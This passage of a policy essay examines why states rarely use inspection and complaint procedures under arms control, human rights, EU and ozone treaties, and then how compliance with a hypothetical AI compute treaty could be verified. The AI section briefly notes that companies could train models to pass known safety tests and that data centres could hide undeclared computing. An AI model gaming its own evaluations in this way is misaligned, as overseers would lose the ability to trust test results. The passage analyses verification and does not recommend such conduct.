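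Governments have often suspected each other of violations. In the convention's early years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, and Cuba accused the United States of breaches at the Guantanamo Bay naval base. The accusations against Iran continue. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, published in February 2026 by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American advocacy group, compiles American and Israeli disclosures about an alleged secret programme.

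The most striking missed opportunity to request an inspection came in April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma. The United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus. OPCW inspectors had visited Barzah twice under a special decision of the Executive Council and found no sign of a violation. But the Syrian government had more than five weeks' warning of the first visit, and the inspectors did not see every area. Greengarden argues that governments able to aim missiles at particular buildings could easily have specified a perimeter around them for inspection. He is right, but the governments may have been reluctant to let inspectors test their intelligence in public.

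The OPCW's secretariat explains the lack of requests by noting that negotiators designed the procedure for "a different security and political environment", and that governments have asked for less formal missions instead. Inspectors have gone on such missions to Syria, Ukraine, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany and Britain. Barry de Vries's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Lieber Institute, 2026) likewise finds that states hesitated to use challenge inspections over Syria and relied on ad hoc missions under the Director-General's general authority. These missions can collect facts without one government formally challenging another.

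A second reason is that states fear an inspection will find nothing. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that an OPCW mission to Syria that found nothing would give Russia "ammunition" to discredit the organisation. She was talking about visits to attack sites, but a challenge inspection is riskier for the accuser. If the OPCW's Executive Council decides that the accuser abused its right to request one, it can consider making that state pay some of the costs.

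States also disagree about when the treaty allows them to request an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust all other consultations first. The text doesn't support this. It asks parties to consult first "whenever possible", but "without prejudice" to the right to request an inspection. A state could still use the argument as an excuse to keep inspectors waiting at the airport.

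The secretariat has tried to stay ready for challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use. In May 2025, 13 people practised both in Slovakia with live chemical agents. Member states have done less to prepare. At the end of that month, 51 of them had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, although the convention requires it, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use.

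### Asking questions instead

Governments do use a milder part of Article IX. Under paragraph 4, a state can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another state, which has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can ask for more, and the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available information. The requesting state can then ask for a special session of the Council and, if the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, a special session of all the parties.

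In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Because epibatidine is both a toxin and a toxic chemical, the five states could have used either the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. They chose the chemical convention, which has an agency, and put their questions to Russia under paragraph 4 on 5 March. Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline, and France followed up in May, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records.

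Asking questions was a sensible choice. Inspectors arriving two years after the death would have found little at the prison, and the five governments could not have named a better site without knowing where the poison was made or stored. But a state can answer questions on time without revealing anything.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. A preparatory organisation in Vienna already operates most of the planned network of more than 300 monitoring facilities. Its sensors pick up shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. They detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and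 2017.

The organisation's data centre processes the signals, estimates when and where each event took place, and screens out events that look natural, such as earthquakes. It sends the results and the raw data to member states. Under the treaty, the states judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

This solves one problem that the Seabed Treaty left open, because a small country gets the same data as a superpower and doesn't have to rely on an ally's intelligence. Its government still has to decide whether to accuse another country. Once the test ban treaty is in force, only a state party will be able to request an on-site inspection, so the staff in Vienna would have to wait for a government to ask even if they saw clear signs of an explosion. The state can base its request on the network's data, its own national technical means or both.

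The request would then go to an Executive Council of 51 states, which would have 96 hours to decide. At least 30 members would have to vote for the inspection, so abstaining would have the same effect as voting no. Once at work, the inspectors would send the council a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection would continue unless a majority of all council members voted to end it.

### Red light and green light

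The chemical weapons treaty uses a "red-light" rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless enough council members vote to stop it, while the nuclear test treaty uses a "green-light" rule, under which enough members must vote to approve it. Lynn Klotz and Mark Sims, of a Federation of American Scientists working group, compared the two rules in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) and found that the difference between them depends heavily on abstentions.

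Suppose a council has 40 members. One state requests an inspection of another, and 16 members support it, eight oppose it and 16 abstain. The same 40 opinions produce different results depending on the rule:

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, three-quarters of all members | 30 to stop it | Inspection goes ahead |
| Red light, majority of all members | 21 to stop it | Inspection goes ahead |
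| Green light, majority of all members | 21 to approve it | No inspection |
| Green light, three-quarters of all members | 30 to approve it | No inspection |
| Majority of those voting | 13 of 24 to approve it | Inspection goes ahead |

That many abstentions would not be unusual. Klotz and Sims found that on average about 20% of members abstained in recent UN General Assembly votes, and up to 50% in some. They found abstentions especially common on resolutions that criticised particular states, and expected even more in votes on inspections because those votes are politically sensitive and rushed.

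Both rules can go wrong when they count abstentions. Suppose the evidence is strong, but 12 of the 40 members abstain, six because they are unsure and six because they are allied with the accused. The other 28 vote for the inspection, but a three-quarters green-light rule blocks it because 30 votes are needed to approve it. Now suppose the evidence is weak, and 12 members abstain, six because they are unsure and six because they dislike the accused. The other 28 vote to stop the inspection, but under a three-quarters red-light rule it goes ahead because 30 votes are needed to stop it.

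Klotz and Sims therefore recommended counting only the votes cast. The choice between red-light and green-light voting then no longer matters, because requiring 40% to approve an inspection is the same as requiring 60% to stop it. In their simulations, counting only the votes cast made councils more likely to approve requests based on strong evidence and reject those based on weak evidence.

A weakness of the proposal is that if most governments abstained, a vote of three to two could send inspectors into a country or keep them out. Requiring a minimum number of votes would help, but it would also restore some of the power of abstention. Wrongly blocking an inspection is more serious than wrongly allowing one, because it could leave a weapons programme in place, while an unjustified inspection would disrupt an innocent state and perhaps expose a few of its secrets. That is a good reason to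 prefer red light, at least where the inspected state can protect unrelated secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a voting rule that strongly favours the accuser. The 12-hour limit on voting to block an inspection also helps, since many ambassadors would struggle to get instructions from their capitals in time. But the rule applies only once a state requests an inspection, and no state ever has.

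### The draft biological weapons protocol

In the 1990s, negotiators worked on a protocol to give the Biological Weapons Convention its own organisation and inspections. By 1998 they had proposals for both the chemical convention's red-light rule and a green-light rule that required approval from three-quarters of the whole council.

They also had to decide how a case would get from the new organisation to the UN. Nicholas Sims (1999), in *Article V*, examined the October 1999 draft, which allowed the conference of all the parties to bring a case to the UN's attention, or the executive council to do so if the case was "particularly grave and urgent". The draft used "may", whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention uses "shall" for cases of particular gravity. The members could therefore have chosen not to report a violation to the UN, even after inspectors had confirmed it.

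The negotiators could not agree whether to mention the Security Council. Some governments distrusted it because of its power to intervene and its permanent members' privileges, and preferred the General Assembly. They also objected to the phrase "collective measures", which reminded them of action under Security Council resolutions, and wanted "joint measures" instead. Nicholas Sims thought it would be strange to omit the Security Council, since complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention already go there. He favoured naming both bodies.

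The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. The protocol would have added to the Convention without replacing its complaint clause. If the new organisation had refused to investigate, the accusing state could still have gone to the Security Council, though it would have had to explain the refusal.

### Who may assign blame in Syria

An agency can also have the power to confirm that somebody used a banned weapon but not to identify who did. The OPCW created a fact-finding mission for Syria in 2014, but its mandate did not include establishing who was responsible. A separate panel, run jointly by the OPCW and the UN, had that task. According to The Century Foundation, the panel concluded in 2016 that Syrian government forces had carried out at least three chlorine attacks, which the government denied.

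The joint panel needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal in late 2017. Britain and other governments then took the question to the members of the OPCW, where no state has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020 the new investigation team made the findings against Syrian forces that later went to the Executive Council.

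Russia and its allies objected that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the vote had turned a technical organisation into a political one. The second objection has some basis, because the OPCW had usually worked by consensus and the 82 states in favour were fewer than half of its members. But the joint panel had already depended on the consent of Russia, Syria's closest ally, because Russia had a veto in the Council. The new team also found that Islamic State militants had used chemical weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it existed only to accuse the Syrian government.

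### Ukraine's request

On 8 July 2025 Ukraine asked the OPCW's Director-General to "take steps towards establishing an independent and impartial mechanism" to investigate alleged Russian use of chemical weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports. Four days earlier, Dutch and German intelligence agencies had reported that Russian troops were routinely using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches. Russia denied it.

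OPCW Director-General Fernando Arias promised more monitoring along the front line and invited Ukraine to discuss its proposed mechanism with the other members. A majority of them might have to support it, according to a Reuters report summarised in IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025). No such mechanism appears to have been created by late 2026. At an OPCW session that year, Ukraine's representative, Andriy Kostin, was still stressing the need for one that could identify perpetrators, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*.

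Ukraine could have requested an investigation of alleged use on its own territory without first winning a majority. But Ukraine wanted a formal finding against Russia, and as Greengarden describes the procedure, it does not identify who used the weapons. Ukraine could also have requested a challenge inspection of a suspected depot in Russia or in occupied territory, but it would have needed to know which depot to inspect. Finding a stock of chloropicrin there might not prove much, since the chemical also has agricultural uses.

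A request for a challenge inspection would probably have survived a vote in the Executive Council. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Council, receiving 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained afterwards that states with shared military and political interests now controlled more than a third of the seats, the Russian state outlet Vesti reported (Telyashev, 2026). A third of the Council is about 14 seats, and 11 members can guarantee that a challenge inspection goes ahead by refusing to vote against it. If Tarabrin is right, Russia's critics already have enough seats to keep any such request from being voted down, but none of them appears to have made one.

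## Why states rarely complain about each other: human rights, EU and environmental treaties

States may avoid challenge inspections for reasons specific to chemical weapons, because the evidence is often secret and the accusation is so grave. Treaties on human rights, the European Union and the ozone layer can help test this, because they let both states and others start cases about the same obligations. If the others bring thousands of cases and states bring almost none, a lack of violations cannot explain why states rarely complain. None of these procedures leads to the Security Council, so they are useful only for comparing who starts cases.

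| Treaty | Cases by one state against another | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | None known | Thousands of complaints from individuals |
| Convention against Torture | None known | More than a thousand complaints from individuals |
| Convention on Racial Discrimination | 3, all in 2018 | Complaints from individuals, in much smaller numbers |
| European Convention on Human Rights | More than 30 since 1953 | 59,800 applications pending in October 2026, nearly all from private parties |
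| EU treaties | 10 | About 4,200 court cases from the European Commission |
| Montreal Protocol | None known | Cases from the secretariat and from defaulting states |

### Three complaints to UN committees

Each of the three UN human rights treaties in the table has a committee of independent experts that monitors compliance. Under the Covenant and the Convention against Torture, one state can complain about another only if both have declared that they accept the procedure. The Covenant's *Article 41*, which the African Court reproduces, forbids the committee to receive complaints about a state that has not made the declaration.

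The Racial Discrimination Convention has no such condition. Any of its 182 parties can complain about any other, even if it has not been harmed itself. According to Reilly and Trout's report on a 2021 seminar, *Inter-state Complaints in International Human Rights Law*, the Convention's drafters copied the procedure from a 1954 draft of the Covenant. Governments later made the Covenant's version optional but did not change the Convention's.

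All three complaints came under this compulsory procedure. Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in March 2018, and Palestine complained about Israel that April. Until then, the procedure had not been used for about half a century, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Towards an amicable solution in the universal human rights system*. No state appears to have filed another complaint by late 2026.

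The procedure is slow, and its outcome is only advisory. The committee forwards the complaint to the accused state, which has three months to explain itself. If the two states cannot settle the matter, either can send it back to the committee, which decides whether it may hear the case. A separate conciliation commission then establishes the facts and recommends a solution. The committee's 1986 rules covered only the first of these steps, so the committee had to write the rest in 2019, when three cases were already waiting.

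Palestine filed its complaint against Israel on 23 April 2018, and the committee took until 12 December 2019 to decide that it had jurisdiction, according to CERD's *Inter-State communication submitted by the State of Palestine against Israel* (2019). It ruled the complaint admissible in April 2021 and set up the conciliation commission in February 2022. The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq refers to a report that the commission has since produced. Qatar's two cases ended by agreement, the second in January 2023, according to UN News' *Resolution of ‘racism’ complaint brought by Qatar against UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2023).

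The optional declarations partly explain the lack of state complaints under the other two treaties, since a government that expects complaints can choose not to accept the procedure. But states that had accepted it could have complained about each other, and apparently none did. Individuals, too, can complain only about a state that has accepted individual complaints, yet they have filed thousands.

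### The European Court of Human Rights

States use the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg more often. By the court's count, they have brought more than 30 cases against each other since the European Convention took effect in 1953. Tim Eicke, a judge there, told the 2021 seminar that states had brought 28 by that October, 16 of them since 2007. They have brought at least four more since then.

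Cases between states are still a tiny part of the European Court of Human Rights' work. The court's *Statistics* (2026) show 59,800 applications pending at the end of October. In June, 15 pending cases were between states, according to the court's *Questions-réponses sur les affaires interétatiques* (2026).

The court can give a complaining state much more than the UN committees can, because its judgments are binding and may include compensation. It has ordered Russia to pay Georgia more than €253 million for more than 29,000 victims of abuses that followed the hardening of boundary lines after the two countries' 2008 war. A state can also challenge a whole pattern of abuse without first going to the accused country's own courts, as an individual normally must.

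Twelve of the 15 pending cases arise from two conflicts, between Russia and Ukraine and between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Over the longer record, about two thirds of the application numbers on the court's list of *Inter-State applications* come from these two conflicts and two others, Russia's with Georgia and Turkey's with Cyprus.

In most of the other recent cases, the complaining government was protecting its own citizens or companies. Slovakia sued Belgium in 2025 over the death of a Slovak man after an incident with Belgian police at Charleroi airport. Latvia sued Denmark over the planned extradition of a Latvian to South Africa, and dropped the case after he returned to Latvia. Slovenia wanted Croatian courts to let a Slovenian bank collect debts it was owed.

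The clearest exceptions are decades old. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands sued Greece on behalf of Greeks in 1967, after army officers seized power there, and again in 1970.

### The Commission and the member states

The European Union offers the clearest comparison, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, and other member states can each take a member state to the same court for breaking the same law. The Commission can sue under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and member states can sue under Article 259.

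The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* list 4,210 actions against member states between 1952 and 2025, but do not separate the two articles. Maastricht University's *“Member State v Member State” and other peculiarities of EU Law* counts eight actions brought by other member states up to 2019. Since then, the Czech Republic has sued Poland and Italy has sued Austria, bringing the total to ten, or about one in 400 actions.

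Eunews (2026) reports that the Commission opened 552 new infringement procedures in 2025 and referred 71 cases to the court. It also closed 554 older procedures, so its caseload stayed about the same.

The ratio exaggerates how many serious grievances governments let pass. Many of the Commission's cases are about states missing the deadline to put an EU directive into national law, which may do little harm to other countries. The Commission also employs people to look for breaches, while foreign ministries have many other duties. Even so, it is hard to believe that only ten breaches in seven decades did enough damage across a border to justify a lawsuit.

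A state that wants to sue another under Article 259 must first take the matter to the Commission. Both governments submit their arguments and the Commission gives an opinion, though the state may sue without one. The Commission can also take over the case, which governments mostly prefer. Dagilyte, writing about Hungary's unsuccessful 2012 case against Slovakia, says governments ask the Commission to act "for political reasons".

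A government may sue another when the European Commission agrees with its complaint but doesn't bring the case itself, as in Italy's dispute with Austria. Austria restricts lorries on the motorways that link Italy with Germany through the Alps. The Commission sued over earlier bans on the same route and won in 2005 and 2011, but Austria later introduced new ones. In May 2024 the Commission agreed with Italy that the new measures were unjustified, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Truck driving bans*, but this time it left the lawsuit to Italy. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-524/24* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the court's adviser recommended ruling against three of Austria's four measures. On the fourth, a limit on how many lorries may enter per hour, he thought Italy had not shown that it restricted trade. The court appears not to have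 ruled by late 2026.

The other cases were also about direct grievances, including disputes over fishing, wine labels, a motorway charge and a coal mine near a border. Governments have not used Article 259 for breaches that mainly harm the accused state's own people. The legal scholar Dimitry Kochenov proposed in *Biting Intergovernmentalism* (2015) that they use it against members that undermine the rule of law. At the end of 2020 the Dutch parliament told its government to sue Poland for interfering with Polish judges. According to RevDem's *Adding Bite to the Member States’ Rule of Law Bark?* (2021), the government answered that it would sue only as a last resort, after oversight by EU institutions. The Netherlands does not appear to have sued.

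### Who reports breaches of the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its noncompliance procedure, which dates from the early 1990s, can start in three ways. A party that doubts another's compliance can write to the secretariat with supporting information. The secretariat can raise a possible breach that it notices, after giving the party time to explain. A party that cannot meet its obligations despite its best efforts can report itself. In each case, a committee of ten governments examines the matter and makes recommendations to the meeting of all the parties.

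In practice the secretariat has started most cases. Every party must report each year how much of the controlled chemicals it has produced, imported and exported, and the secretariat compares the figures with the limits. Some states have reported their own problems. In 1995 Russia, speaking also for Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, told the other parties that the five countries would have trouble meeting the coming deadline. No party appears to have ever used the procedure to accuse another.

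Self-reporting makes sense under this treaty because the committee usually responds with a timetable for returning to compliance and may recommend financial help, and because a state that keeps quiet will probably be found out through its own figures. Neither reason would apply to a government hiding a weapons programme.

The procedure is much weaker against breaches that do not appear in the annual reports. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas once common in insulating foam, had been rising for several years. Later measurements showed that a large part of the increase came from eastern China. Governments discussed the problem at the protocol's meetings, China tightened its enforcement, and emissions fell. But no government seems to have filed a formal complaint, even after the measurements were published.

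### Testing six explanations

The explanations that best fit these counts are that complaining harms diplomatic relations and that each government would rather another government did it. Lack of evidence, doubt that complaining would work, better alternatives and fear of retaliation each explain less.

Lack of evidence does not seem to be the main reason states rarely complain, because they rarely do so even when the evidence is public. Austria published its lorry bans, so Italy could learn of them without spying, and the Commission sues over public laws every year. Human rights groups document abuses in great detail, and individuals bring their own evidence to the committees, but governments hardly ever use any of it in a complaint. Lack of evidence was a problem in Sverdlovsk and may partly explain the disuse of arms control procedures, but better evidence would probably not be enough to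 make states complain.

If states hold back because they expect complaints to be futile, they should complain most where complaints achieve most. This roughly fits the gap between Strasbourg's 30-odd cases and the UN committees' three, but not the EU figures. EU states rarely bring cases against each other, although the EU's court ruled against the accused state in 1,285 of the Commission's 1,418 cases (91%) between 2002 and 2018. The Commission picks its cases carefully, so a government could not count on the same success, but it would hardly think the court ineffective. States with cases against Russia kept pursuing them even when Russia was unlikely to pay. They presumably valued the judgment itself, which suggests that a procedure can attract complaints even if it cannot enforce its rulings.

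States sometimes have better alternatives to complaining about each other, but this isn't the main reason they rarely complain. In the EU, the Commission will often pursue a case so that a state doesn't have to. The Racial Discrimination Convention has a separate clause that lets a state sue at the International Court of Justice. Georgia, Ukraine, Qatar, Armenia and Azerbaijan have all used that clause since 2008, more states than have gone to the convention's own committee. But if alternatives were the main explanation, states would complain most where nobody else could act effectively. The UN committees have nothing like the Commission, yet they receive even fewer complaints from states. In Strasbourg, cases between states became more common after 1998, when everyone covered by the European Convention on Human Rights became able to go directly to the court.

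A government that waits for others to act will sue only when a breach hurts it in particular, not when the harm is spread widely. The subjects of the EU cases fit this pattern very well, as do the smaller disputes in Strasbourg. Poland's treatment of its judges worried many governments, but the Netherlands would have borne the burden of a lawsuit alone, while the benefits went to everyone. *Exploring the Potential and Political Feasibility of 'Biting Intergovernmentalism' in the EU*, an interview study, also concludes that the use of Article 259 in such cases is caught in a "collective action trap". The four governments that sued Greece may have avoided this problem by acting together, so that none faced the Greek regime's anger alone.

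If governments avoid complaints to protect diplomatic relations, those on good terms should seldom sue each other, and those that have already fallen out should do so more readily. The Strasbourg cases support this. It would also explain why EU governments prefer to let the Commission sue, since a government can then get its lawsuit without putting its name on it. This motive is hard to separate from waiting for others to complain, because either could keep a government with no direct stake silent. Protecting relations better explains why enemies bring most of the cases, though it explains what friendly states sue about less well than waiting for others does.

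Fear of retaliation is the hardest explanation to test. If it is right, we should see countersuits, and governments with poor records should avoid starting cases. Enemies do countersue. Azerbaijan sued Armenia exactly a month after Armenia sued it in 2020, and Russia lodged a case against Ukraine in 2021, which the court later struck out. But none of the eight EU cases whose parties are named above or in the Maastricht list was a reply to an earlier one. Italy has faced 669 actions in the EU's court, more than any other member, and still sued Austria. However, governments can also retaliate outside the courts, for instance through trade or a vote on something else. Governments that expected this would not complain, and the case counts would not show why.

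### Why enemies file most of the cases

A government at war has already suffered most of the diplomatic damage that suing its enemy would cause. It is usually the main victim, so it has little reason to wait for another state to sue. It can gather evidence by interviewing refugees and released prisoners, and its own public will probably approve of the lawsuit. A judgment may also help it in later negotiations or win it support abroad.

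Such governments also use whatever treaty gives them access to a court or committee, even if it covers only part of the dispute. Qatar's real quarrel with its neighbours was over what it called a blockade, but it complained of racial discrimination against Qataris. The United Arab Emirates objected that the Convention covers discrimination by "national origin", not by nationality. The UN committee decided it could hear the complaint, but the International Court of Justice upheld the same objection in Qatar's parallel lawsuit.

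States can end cases, as well as start them, for political reasons. Qatar's complaints ended by agreement, which helped regional peace but left no finding on whether anyone had broken the Convention. Armenia and Azerbaijan made a political pledge to withdraw their cases, and Strasbourg Observers (2025) warns that this raises hard questions about claims involving hundreds of thousands of victims. All seven cases from that conflict were still pending in June 2026. If only states can start cases, they may give them up in exchange for something the victims never asked for. The Commission can also drop a case for political reasons, but it has no border or prisoners of its own to negotiate over.

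Hostility between states affects which violations reach a court, but it does not make the accusations false. Cyprus, Georgia and Ukraine all had strong political reasons to sue, and all have won important judgments. Judges in Strasbourg can rule impartially on every case and still receive complaints from other states mostly about countries whose neighbours are already their enemies. If an equally bad violation happens in a country with friendly neighbours, the complaint will usually have to come from an individual.

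### Could an unused procedure still deter?

These procedures could still be useful if the fear of a complaint deters violations. That is hard to rule out for the Seabed Treaty. For human rights and EU treaties, cases brought in other ways give a rough measure of how often states break the rules. The Commission has won well over a thousand cases against governments that other member states could also have sued under Article 259, so the threat of such a suit did not deter those violations.

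A narrower and more plausible version of the argument is that the possibility of a lawsuit may help two governments settle a dispute before either files. Several cases also settled after filing. Turkey settled with Denmark in 2000 over the alleged ill-treatment of a Danish prisoner, paying money and expressing regret. The Czech Republic and Poland reached an agreement over the Turów coal mine. Environmental groups then asked the Commission to have that agreement suspended, and ClientEarth's *Turow case* argues that a state suing in its own interest is no substitute for the Commission acting in the public interest.

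A threat to sue also works better when it comes from a party that often sues. In 2016 the Commission was about to take Austria to court because air pollution in the Tyrol exceeded EU limits. Austria tightened its restrictions on lorries, and the region has met the limits since 2020. Italy could have sued over the restrictions at any time, but that did not stop Austria from tightening them.

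## What evidence of an AI treaty breach would exist, and who would hold it

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force both limits advanced AI development and employs inspectors to check states' compliance. In September, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading American AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In November, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) described proposed limits that outsiders could verify and audit.

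Suppose a treaty forbids each party to let anyone train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing, and requires each party to declare its large data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) say they would rather ban dangerous AI directly. They argue that nobody understands the dangers well enough to write such a ban, so they use large training runs as a proxy for dangerous AI.

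Researchers measure training in arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a cap, ranging from 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷. The cap largely determines how hard a breach would be to detect. The table gives rough times for reaching different caps with H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, assuming each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

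| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |

Only an enormous facility could break the treaty within a few months under the highest cap, but a fairly small one could do it in two weeks under the lowest cap, before most governing boards would have met.

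Several kinds of evidence could help to expose a breach:

| Evidence | What it can show | Who holds it | How far others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where a large data centre is, and roughly how big | Anyone who buys them | Almost fully |
| Power readings | How hard the machines are working | The operator and its electricity supplier | Only with their cooperation |
| Chip sales records | How many chips a buyer received | Chip makers and sellers | By comparing several companies' records |
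| On-site inspection | Which machines are there and how they are connected | The inspectors | By a second visit |
| Hardware and workload records | What the chips computed | The AI company or cloud provider | Well, but only if they trust the recording equipment |
| Model tests | What a finished model can do | The company and any testers it admits | By repeating the tests, with access |
| Whistleblowers | That a secret project exists, and its purpose | A few employees | Through documents or a site visit |
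| Intercepted communications | Plans and orders | A national intelligence agency | Hardly at all |

### What outsiders can see

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres using commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its database began with 13 sites in the United States (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*) and had grown to 86 sites by September 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). On 3 December 2026 the group estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%.

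Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the building gives off, and from that its power use and the number of chips inside. The estimate for one Google building in Nebraska almost exactly matched the cooling capacity stated in a permit. But the estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts, because the analysts had mistaken one type of cooling for another.

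The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

If a state left a site of that size out of its declaration, other governments could probably show the omission with pictures that anyone can buy, but they could not show what the chips were computing. Epoch AI often cannot even tell which company is using a data centre, because rental deals are often secret.

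Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. The cooling equipment of a smaller site looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. They acknowledge that this limit comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

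Electricity records have a similar weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often this method would raise false alarms.

### Following the chips

Sales records could help with sites that satellites miss. A few companies control the supply of advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. An inspectorate could compare what the factories shipped with what the buyers declared.

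Even without access to those records, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, Koopmanschap and Barten report. They expect that more work would reduce the number unaccounted for to around a million. That is enough for ten clusters of 100,000, although missing records don't show that anyone has built such clusters. The public figures rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A treaty could require the companies to disclose the actual numbers.

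Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, note that the more of a known stock of chips an inspectorate accounts for, the smaller any hidden project can be. A secret chip factory would weaken this limit by making chips outside the known stock, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build one for the most advanced chips.

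### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the machines, see how they are connected and check for hidden rooms. Harack and colleagues expect such visits to expose few secrets, because inspectors walking among the servers would see little beyond what they came to check. But a visit would not tell them whether the computing done there last month complied with the treaty.

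For that they would need records of what the chips did. Cloud providers already log which chips a customer used, for how long and with how much network traffic, because they need this information for billing and operations. The difficulty is proving that the logs are honest and complete without seeing the customer's code. Harack and colleagues, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe several ways to do this. One version combines their ideas roughly as follows:

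1. The company declares each large job, including the code, the data and the resulting model.
2. While the job runs, the company hands over short digital fingerprints of its files and intermediate results. A fingerprint does not reveal a file's contents, but the company cannot later substitute a different file without the mismatch showing.
3. A secure data centre that both sides have inspected re-runs a sample of the work and checks the results against the fingerprints.
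4. Verifiers add up the declared work and compare it with how much the chips could have done in that time, using sensors such as power meters. A large gap suggests undeclared work.

The last step is hard to do precisely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under tight conditions, the amount that could stay hidden fell to about 6% of the machines' declared capacity.

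A cryptographic check would release only a short answer from the secure data centre, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". This protects the company, but the answer would be awkward to present as evidence at the Security Council. When Colin Powell showed the Council photographs in 2003, diplomats could look at them and ask what the trucks were for. With a cryptographic check, other governments would have to trust the equipment, or their own engineers' opinion of it.

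### What model tests add

Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily prove it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but would struggle to prove it lacks one. A test that finds a dangerous ability in a model is therefore stronger evidence than one that finds none.

Some treaties could rely heavily on such tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing it widely.

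Model tests alone would not prove a breach of the example treaty, because they do not measure how much computing went into training. A surprisingly capable model might come from an illegal training run or from better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a finding that researchers used fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models. The paper still lists unexplained jumps in ability among the signs worth checking for.

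Safety tests may worry both AI companies and testers, because testers could steal the models and companies could train them to pass known tests. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, worked with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The three ran safety tests on chips designed to keep each side's data private from the other. Baker and colleagues warn that current versions of this technology can probably be hacked.

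### People who know, and agencies that listen

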